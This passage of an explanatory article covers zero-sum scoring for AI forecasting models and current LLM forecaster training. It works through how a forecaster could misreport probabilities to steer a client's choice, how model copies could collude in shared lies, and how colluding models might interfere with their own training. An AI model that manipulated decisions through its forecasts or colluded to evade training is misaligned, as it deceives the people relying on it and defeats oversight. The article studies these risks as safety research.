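If the rival knows nothing and gives both contractors a 50% chance, its score is the same whatever happens, so subtracting it is like subtracting a flat baseline. The informed forecaster therefore still earns 0.131 more if the client hires the weaker contractor, the same gap that led a single forecaster to lie.

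The client's decision rule determines whether the informed forecaster can exploit this gap. If the client averages the forecasts, a false report of 20% for the better contractor lowers that contractor's average to 35%, and the weaker contractor gets the job with 37.5%. If the client believes the more favourable forecast, the lie has no effect because the rival still forecasts 50%. But both contractors then look equally good, and the informed forecaster has no reason to break the tie in favour of the better one.

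Believing the more favourable forecast causes a different problem when a rival is too pessimistic. Suppose the rival correctly gives the better contractor 50% but gives the weaker one only 2%. The informed forecaster can get the weaker contractor hired by giving him slightly more than 50%. That is about twice the true 25%, but the rival's forecast scores even worse, so the informed forecaster gains about 0.30. The rival has no reason to object because it expects its own forecast to score better.

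Hudson and co-authors gave a similar example with two models that predict how people will rate films. If one always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*, the other gains whenever it gets someone to watch that film.

Small gaps in knowledge matter much less. Under the Brier score, a single forecaster gains 0.0625 when it moves the client from the better contractor to the weaker one. If a rival's forecasts are within ten percentage points of the truth, an honest forecaster can gain at most 0.01 from the client's choice, and it would have to know where its rival is wrong. Hudson hopes that equally capable models will have similar enough beliefs to make manipulation not worth the effort, but doesn't expect this to hold for very powerful models.

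Hudson reports on the project's Manifund funding page, *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, that the experimental results held even when the forecasters had different information. In the published paper, the evidence for this comes from the dropout copies, which differ randomly, so neither copy is reliably better informed about a particular action. The film example is a harder test because one model has a lasting blind spot.

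### What the client's choice reveals

Two forecasters may also be equally capable but know different things. Suppose each has one private clue about a new contractor, and each clue is equally likely to be good or bad. The contractor has an 80% chance of finishing on time if both clues are good, 50% if only one is, and 20% if both are bad. A forecaster with a good clue therefore puts the chance at 65%, and one with a bad clue puts it at 35%. Everyone knows that an established contractor has a 55% chance.

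The client believes the more favourable forecast. A forecaster with a bad clue therefore knows that the client will hire the newcomer only if the rival forecaster reports 65%, which means that the rival has a good clue. The newcomer's true chance is then 50%. If the forecaster reports the 35% it believes, it ties with its rival, but if it reports 50%, it wins by 0.047. It does best to forecast what would happen if the client hired the newcomer, given what that choice would reveal about the rival's clue.

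The client also makes a worse decision in this example. Whenever the clues conflict, it hires the newcomer, who has a 50% chance, over the established contractor, who has a 55% chance. This happens because nobody has combined the two clues, even though neither forecaster has made a mistake.

Hudson conjectures that repeated public forecasts could solve this. If forecasters start from the same beliefs and then receive private clues, some combination of scoring and decision rules might lead them to the beliefs they would hold if they pooled everything they knew. The idea resembles Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, under which people who start from the same beliefs can't knowingly continue to disagree. In the example, the forecasters would first announce 35% and 65%, and each would work out the other's clue. Both would then say 50%, and the client would hire the established contractor.

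But a forecaster can lie in the first round. Suppose the one with the bad clue announces 65%. Its rival, who has a good clue, concludes that both clues are good and raises its forecast to 80%. The client hires the newcomer, and the liar, who now reports 50%, gains 0.223. Hudson has not proved that any rule prevents this. After working at length on private information, Hudson wrote on Manifund that a general solution probably doesn't exist without unrealistic assumptions.

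### Copies of one model as rivals

Using copies of one model avoids most of these problems because the copies have the same information. The developer also doesn't have to train a second model. If both copies lack information about some action, their errors cancel and neither has an incentive to steer the client towards it.

But if the copies are too similar, a model might reason that its copy will always report whatever it reports. It would then expect a score of zero whether it gave honest forecasts, lies or random numbers. This removes the reward for accuracy along with the reward for steering, so any slight preference about the outcome could determine what the model reports.

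A forecaster avoids this conclusion if it treats only its own report as under its control, as in causal decision theory. It then considers telling the truth while the other forecasters' reports stay the same, and the zero-sum score rewards it for doing so. Hudson considers it an open problem to ensure that a model reasons this way and continues to do so.

Freezing one copy imposes this way of counting during training. The program treats the rival's forecast as fixed while it adjusts the model's own, so greater accuracy still improves the score. If the program adjusted both copies together, their difference would always be zero and the model would learn nothing. Freezing a copy determines which changes training rewards, but a capable model may still reason differently about its copies once people use it.

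### Collusion

Forecasters could also agree to lie. In *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, Chun and Shachter (2012) consider common zero-sum scores when some of the forecasters, but not all, form a group. They prove that if the group's members disagree, they can coordinate their reports to get a higher total score than they would by telling the truth, whatever happens.

Suppose three people forecast whether the bridge will open on time, and two of them believe 80% and 60%. If both report 70%, their combined Brier score improves by 0.02 whether the bridge is on time or late. Once the average of each person's rivals' scores is subtracted from their own, the pair gains 0.01 either way and the third person loses 0.01. The gain grows with the square of the gap between the pair's beliefs, so two people who believe 80% and 20% would gain nine times as much as two who believe 60%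 and 40%. Chun and Shachter point out that a website could collect people's forecasts, submit coordinated ones in their place and keep the guaranteed profit.

This kind of collusion hides disagreements from the decision maker, but the colluders gain only if a forecaster outside their group loses. Two forecasters competing only against each other can't both gain, because their scores sum to zero. A group whose members already agree can't gain from colluding either. Two forecasters with no other rivals would therefore need another reason to jointly understate how well the better contractor would do, such as a shared interest in which contractor gets the job.

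AI models might have such interests if training gave them goals other than a high score. Hudson and co-authors acknowledge that two such models could reach a compromise and stop competing. One reply is that training would penalise collusion, because a model that told the truth while its rival lied would score higher, and training would reinforce its honesty. To keep colluding, the models would have to interfere with their own training or never try the honest answer.

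That reply is convincing for lies that training tests often, but weaker for lies about actions that the decision maker then avoids. Two copies that both undervalue the better contractor score zero, just as two honest copies would, and their scores stay at zero until one of them happens to report a much higher figure. If neither ever did, no one could tell from their scores whether they were colluding or had made the same mistake.

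### How developers train forecasters now

Developers already train language models on the outcomes of real events. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes training with proper scores such as the Brier score, which penalise overconfidence in a way that rewarding correct answers alone does not. According to *FutureWorld* (2026), one earlier model with 14 billion parameters learned from more than 110,000 resolved questions on the betting site Polymarket.

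Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 5,120 yes-or-no questions that they generated from news articles. For each question, the model made four forecasts using only information from before a cutoff date. Each forecast's reward was its log score minus the average log score of all four. On 293 Metaculus questions, training improved the model's Brier score from −0.247 to −0.179. An untrained model seven times as large scored −0.211.

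Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, also trained their model to search for evidence and to forecast the same event on several dates. They used 1,028 Polymarket events and a reward based on the Brier score, and again subtracted the average reward for a group of attempts. On one set of test questions, the model's top choice was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%.

These rewards look like zero-sum scores, with the model in effect competing against its own other attempts. Subtracting the average reward of four attempts from the reward of one gives exactly three-quarters of the difference between that reward and the average of the other three.

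Developers subtract the average for a different reason, to reduce noise. Ye and colleagues prove that, for given evidence, this doesn't change the expected direction of training if all the attempts share one outcome that doesn't depend on the reports. In that case, the subtraction removes no incentive to steer the outcome, since the reports can't affect it.

The same subtraction offers no protection if each attempt leads to its own decision and outcome. Suppose a developer simulates the contractor choice twice. In one attempt the model is honest, the client hires the better contractor, and the expected score is −0.693. In the other the model lies, the client hires the weaker one, and the expected score is −0.562. Relative to their average, the honest attempt scores −0.065 and the lie scores 0.065, so training reinforces the lie. In Hudson's method, by contrast, both forecasts influence a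 single decision and the developer scores them on the same outcome.

Many developers also divide each relative score by the standard deviation of the scores in its group, which can distort even ordinary forecasts. Ye and colleagues show that, with large groups, this is like training the model on altered probabilities, where each outcome's true probability is divided by the standard deviation of the scores when that outcome occurs. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's attempts cluster closely around 80%. The standard deviation is four times as large if the event doesn't happen, so training pushes the model as though the true chance were about 94%. In tests by Ye and colleagues, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed which outcome the model considered most likely. They leave it out, as do Turtel and colleagues.

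The choice of scoring rule can also matter. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares strictly proper rewards and explains that, although they all have the same ideal forecast, they can teach a model different things when examples are limited.

Both *Future-as-Label* and *AlphaBet* use events that had already ended, so the models could not influence them during training. Turtel and colleagues also use a separate model, which never sees the forecasts, to establish what happened, so the forecaster cannot earn a reward by influencing the record. They did not evaluate what happens when people use the model and its forecasts affect later events, but they say they are exploring such feedback. *FutureWorld* comes closer to that situation by training models on a live stream of questions whose outcomes are still open when the models forecast them.

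Hudson suggests preparing models for forecasts that have consequences by adding training exercises in which a forecast can influence a simple AI decision maker. This would give zero-sum scoring some manipulation to discourage. Older models could generate many of these exercises cheaply. A forecaster might learn to be honest only in situations that resemble the exercises, though Hudson thinks such a narrow lesson would be somewhat unnatural for a model to learn.
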